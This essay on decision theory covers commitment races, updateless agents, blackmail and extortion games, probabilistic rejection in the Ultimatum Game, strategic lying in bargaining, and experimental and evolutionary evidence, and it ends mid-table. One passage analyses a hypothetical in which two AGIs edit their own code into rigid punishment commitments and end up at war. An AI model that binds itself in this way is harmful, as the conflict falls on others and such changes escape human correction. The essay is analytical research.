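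This makes it risky for an agent to think carefully about its opponent, because it may discover a fixed demand and then have a reason to comply. It can avoid this by committing early, but that is when it knows least about game theory and about whom it will meet. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

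Refusing to look doesn't end the race. A driver who wears a blindfold can't be swayed by seeing the other driver throw out his steering wheel. But if she plans to go straight, the blindfold is just another way of being unresponsive, and they crash if he has already thrown his out.

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level) each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet and become locked into a war.

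These two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose two players divide $10, but a rule caps the second player's share at $4. The Nash solution gives them $6 and $4, because no other permitted split has a higher product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player five sevenths of their maximum, about $7.14 and $2.86. If the first player insists on $7.14 and the second on $4, their claims exceed the pot by $1.14. Each player can defend their claim with a respectable theory of fair division, and each thinks the other is bullying them.

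When an agent becomes updateless, it in effect makes a great many commitments at once, all based on what it believes at that moment. Kokotajlo says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself. He worries more about AGIs because they could bind themselves by editing their own code, and because some may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome.

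### Why updatelessness doesn't favour the target

One response is that an updateless agent doesn't need to hurry. Whenever a decision comes up, it can ask what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, and do that. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) agrees that this would prevent some mistakes. For instance, if one of the AGIs punished the other only because it had never considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it could now recognize that solution as reasonable and stop punishing.

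But an agent can understand the other's standard and still want to ignore it, because if its demand depends on the other's, the other can exploit this by asking for more. DiGiovanni points out that when two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence their own, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous choices. Each has a reason to go straight if it thought beforehand that the other would probably swerve, and they may not have started with the same expectations.

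He makes the same objection to the popular proposal of committing to a fair demand and punishing unfair ones. This policy discourages greed only if the other side adapts its policy to yours. You don't adapt yours to theirs because you don't want them to exploit you, so you can't be confident that they will adapt to you. They may instead reason that most people give in to an unconditional demand, and make a large one.

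The argument applies directly to blackmail. A target would like everyone to know that she never pays, and the blackmailer would like everyone to know that he always strikes at anyone who doesn't pay. The possible results, using the sums from Mechanical Blackmail, are as follows.

| | Target pays anyone who would strike regardless | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer threatens only those who will pay** | Depends on who adapts to whom | No threat, and nobody loses anything |
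| **Blackmailer threatens everyone** | Target loses $1,000 and blackmailer gains it | Each loses $1,000,000 |

The blackmailer and the target need almost the same degree of confidence, since each gains by standing firm only if fewer than about one in a thousand opponents do the same. In Mechanical Blackmail, the FDT agent escapes because the story assumes the blackmailer is in the top row. Updatelessness lets the target benefit from that assumption but doesn't make it true.

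DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and none of this implies that hawkish agents will prevail. Fair demands are usually safer than greedy ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. But he argues that an agent with unusual values or beliefs might still think a greedy demand is worth the risk, so we can't rule out conflict just because both sides would regret it.

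FDT agents can also use the logical dependence between similar agents. An FDT driver who meets an exact copy of herself in Chicken knows that if she goes straight, so will the copy, so she won't commit to going straight. DiGiovanni doubts that this helps much when the agents have different origins. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on the opponent, so agents that have faced different opponents may have learned different methods.

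Martín Soto presents the problem as a trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can avoid crashes, but others can exploit this. If it ignores this information, it can't be exploited in this way, but it may crash. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which responses to allow. The right decision depends on its beliefs about other agents, and two agents that begin with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

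Greater intelligence might not solve this. Soto observes that as a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not a copy of themselves. More intelligent bargainers would be better at reaching agreement, but also at finding ways to get a larger share. Showing that the first ability will outgrow the second requires a further argument.

Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Soto would be happy to follow this rule if everyone else did. But an agent that doesn't follow the rule can exploit one that does, because the agent following it will work out that the other has committed and then give way.

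### The formula that surrenders

The player who can plan around the other's reasoning has the advantage in these games. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a method he credits to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The baron chooses his policy by working out how the countess would respond to each option, while she takes his policy as given.

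He does best by copying the countess's move, so she cooperates and both get 3 instead of 1. Suppose each of them then acquires a nuclear bomb, which would be infinitely bad for both if it went off. He now threatens to set off his bomb unless she cooperates, and he defects when she does, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. His advantage, which had helped them both, now helps only him.

An LDT agent can end up in the countess's position instead of the baron's. Arbital gives an example based on the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma in which an LDT agent moves second and takes $3 from a CDT agent. Suppose the first mover is instead a cleverer agent that works out which policy the LDT agent will choose. This agent presses Nuke unless that policy is to cooperate no matter what.

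The second mover has 27 policies, since it can make any of three replies to each of three moves. The LDT agent calculates that 26 of them lead to a loss of $100. The other is unconditional cooperation, which lets the first mover defect and take $3 while the LDT agent gets nothing. Zero is the best result available, so an agent that follows the formula surrenders.

The LDT agent considers different policies for itself but treats the cleverer agent's rule for responding to them as fixed. Like the CDT Proposer who offered $9, it ignores the possibility that its opponent adopted this rule because the LDT agent would give in. In Arbital's words, LDT as written resists only blackmailers "who take a simulated 'No' for an answer".

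According to Arbital, the LDT agent should refuse, or at least refuse often enough that the threat brings no gain. The hoped-for result, which Arbital calls a no-blackmail equilibrium, is that prudent agents make deals that benefit both sides and ignore threats of mutual destruction. Nobody has derived such an equilibrium from a general theory of choice. The existing formula does not produce one, and it is not obvious how to change it so that it does.

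The agent could consider how its whole method of choosing policies affects the rules that others adopt, but an opponent could then respond to that method. A commenter on Soto's post runs into this regress in Chicken with a program called HawkBot, which always goes straight. If the agent's opponents give way to HawkBot, the agent wants to become one. If they foresee that the agent would give way to HawkBot, they will become HawkBots themselves, so the agent should not give way. But an agent that never gives way to HawkBot is itself a HawkBot, and it crashes when it meets another.

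### Rocks and boulders

If a boulder rolls towards your car, you should swerve. Boulders would roll down hills whether or not drivers got out of their way, so a policy of standing firm would kill you without preventing anything. Similarly, in the version of the bargaining game where both players name a sum, you should name $1 against a rock with "$9" painted on it, because you would get nothing if you named more.

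However, if everyone yields to rocks, an agent can benefit from looking like one. Companies do something similar when they send a representative who has no authority to change the terms. The intuitive rule is to yield to a real rock but not to an agent posing as one. This rule is harder to apply when you can't tell them apart, or when the agent changed itself long ago and hid the evidence.

Yudkowsky also appeals to rocks, but he compares the target of a threat to one. In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), he argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because it could behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock with Nuke, since the rock won't respond. An agent therefore benefits from being able to respond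 to offers that help both sides, but not to threats.

But according to the post, the threatener can be a rock too. Such a player nukes even rocks, so nobody can escape extortion by becoming one. The player accepts an occasional explosion to keep the other victims obedient. One reply to the post gives payoffs we can use to check whether this is worthwhile. Mutual cooperation gives each player 10, successful extortion gives the extortionist 15 and the victim 2, and Nuke gives both −100. With these payoffs, extorting everyone is better than cooperating with everyone only if fewer than one player in 23 refuses to give in.

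Another reply is to be a "Prudent Extorter", who extorts only players who will give in and cooperates with those who won't, provided they cooperate in return. This player never has to nuke a rock and so does better against any fixed group of opponents. But if extortionists behave this way, their victims can escape by becoming refusers, which nuking rocks was meant to prevent.

The reply that gives the payoffs also works out when the target should refuse. Suppose a fraction *x* of the other players are "natural" extortionists, produced by some odd process that had nothing to do with the target's policy. The rest become extortionists only if they foresee that the target will give in, and otherwise they cooperate. A target who gives in to extortion is extorted by everyone and gets 2. One who refuses gets −100 from the natural extortionists and 10 from everybody else. Refusing is better when

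$$-100x + 10(1-x) > 2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x < \frac{8}{110} \approx 7.3\%.$$

The person who made this calculation doesn't expect natural extortionists to be nearly that common. We can make the same calculation for the other games by assuming that a player who foresees a refusal settles for an even split of the $10, or a coin toss in Chicken.

| Game | Giving in | Refusing a natural demander | Refusing when others foresee it | Refuse if the natural share is below |
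|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $9 of $10 | $1 | $0 | $5 | 80% |
| Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | −100 | 10 | 7.3% |
| Chicken | −1 | −100 | 2 | 2.9% |

An agent can thus refuse a rock marked "$9" even if most such rocks are just rocks, because a mistake costs it only a dollar. It needs to be much surer that someone is behind the boulder before it stays on course.

It isn't always clear which extortionists should count as natural. One participant asks about an agent that became an extortionist because it expected nearly everyone it met to give in, without ever considering this particular target. The agent acted for gain, but the target's policy did not influence it. On the calculation above, it belongs with the natural extortionists unless the target reasons much like the people whose compliance made extortion attractive. In that case, if the target refused, they would refuse too, and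 the extortionist would have expected to gain less.

This question also undid an optimistic argument in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author argued that agents needn't rush. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side, but it can delay the simulation and think for as long as it likes. Since both sides commit without simulating each other first, each has a reason to choose a demand that will probably be compatible with the other's, such as 49% of a pie. If they misjudge slightly, mild penalties keep the losses small. In the post's example, two agents that each demand 51% get 47% each. The author thought rocks with ultimatums would rarely matter, because no powerful agent could convince others that it was a rock before they had made their own commitments.

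Four days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one without foreseeing the exception. The exception helps the agent whenever it meets such a rock, and can't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes anyone who foresaw it. But if agents add the exception, those who commit without thinking it through get what they demand, and the race may start again.

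A commenter on the post defended refusal differently, arguing that turning down a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock rather than the rock itself. If bargainers often disguise themselves as rocks, other players will learn to suspect all rocks, and the disguise will stop working. The author came to think this might be a better argument than the original, but became less confident that races end fairly.

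The defence depends on whether the prospect of refusal influenced whoever decided to become a rock. That seems unlikely if the decider was too simple to simulate the agent it would later face. The author suggests that a complex agent's decisions may rest on simpler rules, some of which a simple mind could imagine. If it can't, an agent that turns down the rock's $1 loses the money without deterring anyone.

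## Rejecting low offers with a probability

Two bargainers with fixed limits can lose an entire deal because they disagree slightly about what is fair. Yudkowsky's remedy is for the Responder to accept a low offer most of the time and refuse it just often enough that the Proposer doesn't gain by making it. This limits the loss when agents honestly disagree, and gives neither of them a reason to exaggerate what they think they deserve. But it works only if a refusal is final, and it doesn't settle what a fair division is.

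### The acceptance formula

Alignment Forum's *Ultimatum Game* sets out the rule for a pot of $10. Suppose the Responder thinks $5 each is fair, perhaps because it is the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain according to what each player adds on average. If she refused everything below $5, she and a Proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would both get nothing. If she accepted less, a Proposer who foresaw this would offer less. She therefore accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

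$$p(q)=\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

The Proposer keeps 10 − *q*, so the fraction is his fair share divided by the share he is trying to take.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

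The Proposer's average gain is the amount he keeps multiplied by the chance that she accepts:

$$(10-q)\,p(q)=5\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{0.01}.$$

For any offer below $5, the fraction is less than 1, so the Proposer averages less than the $5 he could have had for certain. By offering $1 instead of $5, he loses only three cents on average, while the Responder loses $4.45. The rule only has to ensure that he gains nothing by offering her less, so their losses don't need to be equal.

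With an exponent of exactly 1, the Proposer would average $5 whatever he offered, so he would have no reason to prefer a fair offer. The extra 0.01 gives him a small reason. A larger exponent gives him a stronger one but wastes more money. With an exponent of 2, the Responder accepts $4 only 69% of the time, so the Proposer averages $4.17 from that offer. As the exponent grows, the rule approaches a fixed $5 threshold.

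A penalty of a few cents deters only a Proposer who is almost certain he faces this rule. If more than about 0.7% of Responders accepted any offer, he would do better offering everybody $1.

The Proposer can protect himself in the same way against a Responder who refuses anything below $9. According to the Alignment Forum page, he should offer her $9 at most 55% of the time. She then averages at most $4.95, less than the $5 she would get from an even split. He averages at most 55 cents, compared with $1 if he always gave in, but a Responder who foresees his policy has no reason to demand $9.

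The Responder's average also depends on the Proposer's other offers. If he offered $5 the rest of the time and she was secretly willing to take it, she would average $7.20. In the page's example, he offers $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so a Responder who insists on $9 averages $4.50.

As with rocks and boulders, the responder should treat a robot that demands $9 as he would a person who demands $9, if he thinks somebody designed it. But a farmer shouldn't reject a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

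### Why bargainers have to waste something

Under the formula, small disagreements cost little money. If the Proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and offers it, the Responder accepts 99.8% of the time, and together they lose an average of two cents. In the used-car example, suppose the seller who thinks she deserves 60% of the $3,000 gain applies the formula to the buyer's offer of $6,500. The buyer would keep $1,500 of the gain, and she thinks he deserves $1,200, so she accepts with probability (1,200/1,500)^1.01, or about 80%. They lose about $600 of the gain on average, compared with all of it if she turned the offer down.

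It would be better to lose nothing, but Armstrong's *In the pareto world liars prosper* proves that a procedure that never wastes anything will sometimes reward lying. The proof covers procedures that treat the players equally when their positions are the same and always pick a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The outcome can be a lottery between several options.

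The proof uses two cases. Each pair of numbers gives X's utility, then Y's. In the rich case, the players can choose (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) or (0.55, 0.55), and the procedure has to pick (0.95, 0.95), the best equal outcome. In the poor case, they can choose (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4), and the procedure has to pick (0.55, 0.55).

Suppose that Y lies in the rich case and claims that (0.95, 0.95) is worth only 0.4 to him. In the poor case, X lies instead and claims to value (0.4, 0.6) at 0.6 and (0.6, 0.4) at 0.95. The declared options are then identical in the two cases, so the procedure must choose the same declared outcome in both. That outcome is Pareto optimal only if it is on the line segments from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and from there to (1, 0).

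If the outcome comes before (0.95, 0.4) on this line, Y gains by lying in the rich case. He gets a lottery between options that are really worth 1 and 0.95 to him, instead of the 0.95 he would get by being honest. If the outcome is (0.95, 0.4) or comes after it, X gains by lying in the poor case. She gets at least 0.6, instead of the 0.55 she would get by being honest. So one of the two lies must succeed.

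*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) shows that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows the other player's preferences can obtain any available option that both players really prefer to no deal, simply by claiming to prefer no deal to every other option. For example, if the car seller convinced everyone that the car was worth $7,900 to her instead of $5,000, the Nash solution would set the price at $7,950 instead of $6,500. If both players lie like this, they usually end up without a deal.

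Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* extends the result to every bargaining solution. A liar can choose any outcome that the solution would produce for some possible partner. The only procedures he finds that give no reason to lie are versions of drawing lots to decide who dictates the outcome, and they lose much of the gain from trade.

Yudkowsky's response was to accept a little waste. His 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, while the other agent honestly thinks that you should get 11 and it should get 13. Agreeing to (11, 13) would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness.

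But you can safely agree to (10, 11). The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing by holding a different standard. It can safely agree too, because you get less than the 11 it thought you deserved. Both of you do better than the 8 you would each get from constant defection. In the Ultimatum Game, where the Responder can only accept or refuse, she can create intermediate outcomes like this by refusing some of the time. The later post *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which the player doesn't feel exploited.

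In a comment on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. In this example the result is (11, 12), which both agents prefer to (10, 11). An agent's idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff, so neither can gain by changing it. But either agent can harm the other without lowering its own payoff.

One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whichever option is worse for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Under Armstrong's compromise, a pirate would lose nothing by claiming that the other player deserves almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's version, a player loses a little with each step away from fairness, which is also the effect of the extra 0.01 in the exponent.

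### Swerving 97% of the time

The same approach works in other games if a player knows how much the other side would get from a fair deal (*F*), from a successful demand (*D*) and from conflict (*C*). The player gives in with a probability *s* that leaves the demand worth less than the fair deal:

$$sD+(1-s)C<F,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s<\frac{F-C}{D-C}.$$

In Chicken, *F* is 2 (from the coin toss), *D* is 5 and *C* is −100, so the limit is 102/105, or about 97.1%. If one driver swerves 97% of the time, the other averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 by committing to go straight, which is less than the 2 from agreeing to the coin toss.

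Against a committed opponent, a driver who swerves 97% of the time averages −3.97, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving. The rule is therefore much safer than flat refusal when the opponent may be a "natural" demander. Suppose again that all other demanders settle for a fair deal once they foresee that their demand won't benefit them. We can then calculate how common natural demanders must be before always giving in is the better policy.

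| Game | How often to give in | Demander's average | Own average against a natural demander | Sometimes giving in is better if the natural share is below | Never giving in is better if the natural share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $9 of $10 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 90% | 80% |
| Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma | 95% | 9.25 | −3.10 | 61% | 7.3% |
| Chicken | 97% | 1.85 | −3.97 | 50% | 2.9% |

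The last two columns compare each policy with always giving in. A driver who never swerves needs to be about 97% sure that somebody is behind the boulder, while one who swerves 97% of the time needs to be only about 50% sure. The demander would lose so much in a crash that a 3% chance of one is enough to make the demand unprofitable.

The calculation requires accurate knowledge of the other side's payoffs. Suppose the committed driver would really lose only 5 in a crash. The limit is then 70%, and if the other driver still swerves 97% of the time, going straight is worth 4.70 to him. He therefore has a reason to pretend that he is terrified of crashing. Yudkowsky's rule discourages people from lying about what they think is fair, but it doesn't stop them from lying about their payoffs, and Armstrong's proof was about that second kind of lie. A player who knows nothing about the other side's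 payoffs can be sure only that a zero probability of giving in is low enough.

### Making a second offer

All these figures assume that a refusal destroys the gain. According to the 2013 post, selling a buyer only half as many paperclips can't discourage him from demanding an unfairly low price if he can get the rest next door on the same terms.

A Proposer who can make a second offer has the same advantage. Suppose he opens at 9:1 and offers 5:5 if the Responder refuses. If she accepts the opening offer half the time, he averages $7 and she averages $3. If she accepts it with the formula's probability of 55%, he averages about $7.20. He can do better by starting at $1 and raising his offer a dollar at a time. If she applies the formula to each offer as though it were a separate game, he averages about $8.33 and she averages $1.67.

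Lowering the chance of acceptance won't solve this. If she accepts the first offer with probability *p*, he averages 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) dollars, which is more than $5 unless *p* is zero. Her refusal no longer costs him anything compared with a fair deal, because he gets the fair deal anyway.

She could announce that once she has refused an offer, she will accept nothing more from him. But he may have an honest reason to come back, such as doing worse elsewhere than he expected. She would then turn down a deal that would have helped them both, and she can't easily tell honest second thoughts from a tactic. Alternatively, she could refuse all low offers until he stops improving them, and apply the formula only to the last one. That would give him a reason to pretend that an earlier offer was his last.

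### A visible policy and a shared standard

The post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the idea at work. Before the annual performance review, an employee who ran the risk analytics team at a financial technology company told the boss how the probability of staying would depend on the rating. It would be 100% after the best available rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. Commenters suspected that this was possible only because the company was used to thinking about risk, and that elsewhere the employee might have lost the trust of colleagues.

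The employee rolled the die in private. A CDT agent who wanted to keep the job would have ignored a bad roll, because leaving would no longer affect the rating. Likewise, a CDT Responder who is supposed to refuse $4 after an unlucky roll will take the money. Anyone who uses the rule must be bound to act on the result of the roll, either by a device or by logical precommitment, and the other side must be able to tell that they are bound.

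One commenter doubts that the rule improves on a fixed threshold even then. A Proposer who can see the Responder's policy and cares only about money will offer $5 to someone who always refuses less, while a chance of acceptance might encourage an optimist to offer less. This is true of such a Proposer, but the rule is useful when he has a principle of his own or makes an honest mistake, because a threshold would then leave both players with nothing.

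The same commenter imagines a Proposer who decided to offer 20% before he had heard of the Responder. If she follows the formula, she accepts his $2 with probability 62%. She then averages $1.24 instead of the $2 she would get by always accepting, assuming Responders' policies didn't influence his decision.

The formula also depends on a definition of the fair outcome, and Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" one without justifying it. In general, there is no obvious even split, because utilities have no common scale. We could multiply all of one agent's utilities by ten without changing any of its choices.

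Under the same type of formula, a Responder who thought $9 was her fair share would accept $5 only about 20% of the time. A CDT Proposer would average $0.98 by offering $5 and get $1 for certain by offering $9, so he would offer $9. A Responder can also end up with less by being too greedy. Suppose she accepts each offer with a probability equal to the square of her share. The Proposer's best offer is then two thirds of the pot, which she accepts 44% of the time. She averages $2.96, less than the $5 she would have got by accepting an even split.

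The Alignment Forum's page treats the fair division as something close to a Schelling point, a solution that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If nearly everyone thinks $5 is fair and applies the rule, a player who claims more will average slightly less than $5, and a player who claims less gives money away. This explains why a common standard would last, but not how agents with different standards would come to agree on one.

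This rule discourages greed only in opponents who adapt to it, so DiGiovanni's objection to punishing unfair demands applies here too. The rule makes conflict less likely and less harmful when standards are close, but it can't guarantee that they will be close.

### What people accept

Human Responders refuse low offers much more often than the formula recommends. The acceptance rates on the Alignment Forum page come from *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015). Calvillo and Burgeno showed 306 students at a Californian university 20 offers each, four at every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5 out of $10. The students believed that the offers came from earlier participants, and knew that only some of the students, chosen at random, would be paid.

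| Offer | Formula accepts | Students accepted | Proposer's average from students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

The students accepted $4 offers almost exactly as often as the formula prescribes, though they also refused a few even splits. They rejected offers below $4 far more often than was necessary to make them unprofitable. A Proposer who offers them $3 averages $3.15, but an average slightly below $4.80 would have been enough to make offering $5 the better choice. Alignment Forum's page suggests that the students may be giving the Proposer roughly what he tried to give them, which fits well at $3 and $2 but less well at $4 and $1.

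The page also suggests that harsh refusals might make sense if the population includes doves, who usually accept. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with probability 70%, so that the Proposer averages $4.90 from them. If more than one Responder in 14 is a dove who accepts $3 with probability 90%, the Proposer does better by offering everyone $3 than $5, so the other Responders must refuse more often to deter him. But the students' average rates already include any doves, so doves can't explain why a Proposer who offers $3 to a random student does so badly. They could help explain the harsh refusals only if they were more common outside the experiment, or if Proposers could pick them out.

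The averages could also give the wrong impression of how individual students decided. If every student had accepted each $1 offer with a 20% chance, their individual acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. If every student had always given the same answer to $1 offers, the standard deviation would have been 0.40. Calvillo and Burgeno report 0.38, so most students were probably using fixed thresholds rather than randomizing. The smooth decline comes largely from averaging over students with different thresholds. A Proposer who can't tell these students apart faces the same odds of rejection as if each student were randomizing.

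The exact figures may not apply more widely. In a separate study by Calvillo and Burgeno, 54% of 184 students accepted a single $2 offer, twice the rate in the larger study and close to the formula's 62%. More than 80% of participants in both studies were women. The small chance of being paid may also have reduced what participants expected to lose by refusing.

Students who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers accepted more offers of every size, though the test explained only about 2% of the variation. The best group accepted 92% of $4 offers and 99% of $5 offers, according to estimates on Alignment Forum's page based on the study's graph. A Proposer would average $5.52 from them by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5, so their policy rewards slightly unfair offers. Calvillo and Burgeno think refusal may be an intuitive reaction that careful thinkers suppress, or that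 some students who refused didn't fully understand the game. Neither explanation involves people reasoning their way to the LDT policy, but refusal could still be an instinct with similar effects.

### Refusing only when a better offer was possible

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what the Proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people refuse identical offers at different rates depending on the Proposer's alternatives. In this design, the Proposer chooses between two fixed splits. *Theory of mind deficits partly mediate impaired social decision-making in schizophrenia* uses the same type of game and pairs a split of 8 for the Proposer and 2 for the Responder with one of four alternatives: 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or another 8/2.

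According to *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders refused 8/2 most often when the alternative was more equal. When the alternative was 10/0, 9% refused 8/2 in the experiment by Falk and colleagues, but almost 28% did in a later study by Sutter. *Reciprocity models revisited*, which uses twelve such games, also finds that refusals of 8/2 vary with the alternative. Proposers' choices varied too, with 86% choosing 8/2 when it was the kinder option, compared with 16% to 61% in the other games with two different options.

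A CDT Responder who cares only about money would accept 8/2 in every version. A Responder who disliked unequal outcomes might refuse it, but how often wouldn't depend on what else the Proposer could have offered. Under the formula, the Responder should accept 8/2 about 62% of the time if the Proposer could have chosen 5/5. If his only other option was 10/0, she should always accept, because refusing can't lead to a better offer.

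The experiments therefore count against explanations based only on final payoffs, and they fit the idea that refusal is meant to influence what Proposers offer. But the 9% and 28% who refused when nothing better was available weren't following the LDT policy. The results also fit an ordinary wish to punish people who could have been kinder. A CDT agent can have that wish, and if revenge is worth more than $2 to her, refusing $2 has the best causal consequences.

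Other motives may be involved. Yamagishi, Horita, Mifune and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, found no correlation between people's tendency to refuse unfair offers and how cooperative they were in other games. Participants' answers afterwards suggested that they refused in order to avoid accepting an inferior status.

CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that Responders in experiments in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. They may have disliked inequality even when it benefited them, or wanted to avoid owing a favour that would be hard to return. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a Responder always accepts such offers.

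### How refusal could have evolved

Refusing a low offer costs money, so it is puzzling that evolution left people inclined to do it. One type of explanation is that mistakes cost Proposers more than they cost Responders. A Responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 loses 1 euro. A Proposer who offers 1 euro and is refused, when the Responder would have accepted 2, loses 8. Natural selection therefore removes overly stingy Proposers faster than overly proud Responders, and some refusals persist even though they never benefit anyone who refuses.

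Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, test this explanation by rebuilding two earlier models. In one of them, 100 individuals play each other in both roles, and those who earn more are more likely to reproduce. Each has a fixed offer and a minimum it will accept. In the original version, a mutation replaced a strategy with a random number between 0 and 1. Mutants therefore averaged one half even when the rest of the population was much lower, and this pushed offers and minimums up. Akdeniz and van Veelen instead let each mutation change the old value by at most 0.1. Offers and minimums then stayed lower unless selection was very weak.

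Weakening selection can raise the averages to the levels seen in experiments, but they would drift to one half even with no selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore look at the whole distribution of minimums. In any model where refusing has no benefit, the lowest minimums are the most common and higher ones are steadily rarer. They find that laboratory data don't have this shape.

The students' acceptance rates support the same conclusion. If we assume each student has a fixed minimum, the most common is $4, for 34% of students. About 20% would take $1, and the minimum is $2 for another 7%, $3 for 18% and $5 for 17%. By the same test, Akdeniz and van Veelen also reject the idea that people are selfish but make random errors.

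An improved version of a model from 2000 adds commitment, which makes refusing low offers profitable overall. Refusing a particular offer still costs the Responder money. But if Proposers can sometimes learn how little she will accept, a Responder who is known to accept less also gets lower offers. This mechanism, which is behind threshold rejection, doesn't require the Responder to reason logically, only to inherit a tendency to refuse that others can detect.

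The model therefore explains why such a tendency could be useful, but doesn't show that people choose as LDT recommends. In an anonymous experiment, the Proposer can't learn an individual Responder's minimum, so the Responder's refusal doesn't affect the offer she receives. She may refuse because she gets angry, and anger could have evolved because it made her ancestors' refusals predictable.

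## Telling a threat from an offer or a refusal

Defenders of logical decision theory often advise agents to ignore threats but accept trades, which requires telling the two apart. People have proposed at least four tests for this. Under three of them, a Responder who refuses $1 on principle and a country that deters a nuclear attack are both making threats. The fourth compares the outcome with a default in which nobody bargained. Under that test, neither has to count as a threat, but only if everyone agrees on the default.

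### Four tests

Suppose a speaker announces that she will respond in a certain way if her target doesn't comply. Her announcement is a threat:

- by the harm test, if the response would leave both of them worse off than if she held back
- by the default test, if complying and defying would both leave the target worse off than if nobody had bargained
- by the incentives test, if she wouldn't respond this way to somebody who couldn't react to incentives
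- by the cost test, if carrying out the response would leave her worse off than never having announced it.

The harm test is the usual definition in game theory, and is close to the rough definition used so far. In Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture from 1959, the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg notes that threats tend to be implausible because punishing would also hurt the threatener. But a threat can be credible even if punishing wouldn't hurt the target more than the threatener, contrary to a common belief that Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) rejects.

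The harm and cost tests can disagree when the speaker has changed her own payoffs. For example, the Responder who promised to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts a low offer is better off refusing $50 out of $100 than accepting it. Her refusal hurts the Proposer but not herself, so she isn't making a threat by the harm test. She is making one by the cost test, because she ends up with nothing and could have taken the $50 if she had never made the promise.

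A commenter on Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) proposed the incentives test as a way to find the default. You ask what the other side would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives, then compare its actual demand with that.

### Five cases

| Case | Harm test | Incentives test | Cost test | Default test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber will shoot unless he gets the money | Threat: shooting risks a long sentence | Threat: he wouldn't shoot someone who couldn't understand him | Threat: he would rather have stayed at home | Threat: the victim would have kept both money and life |
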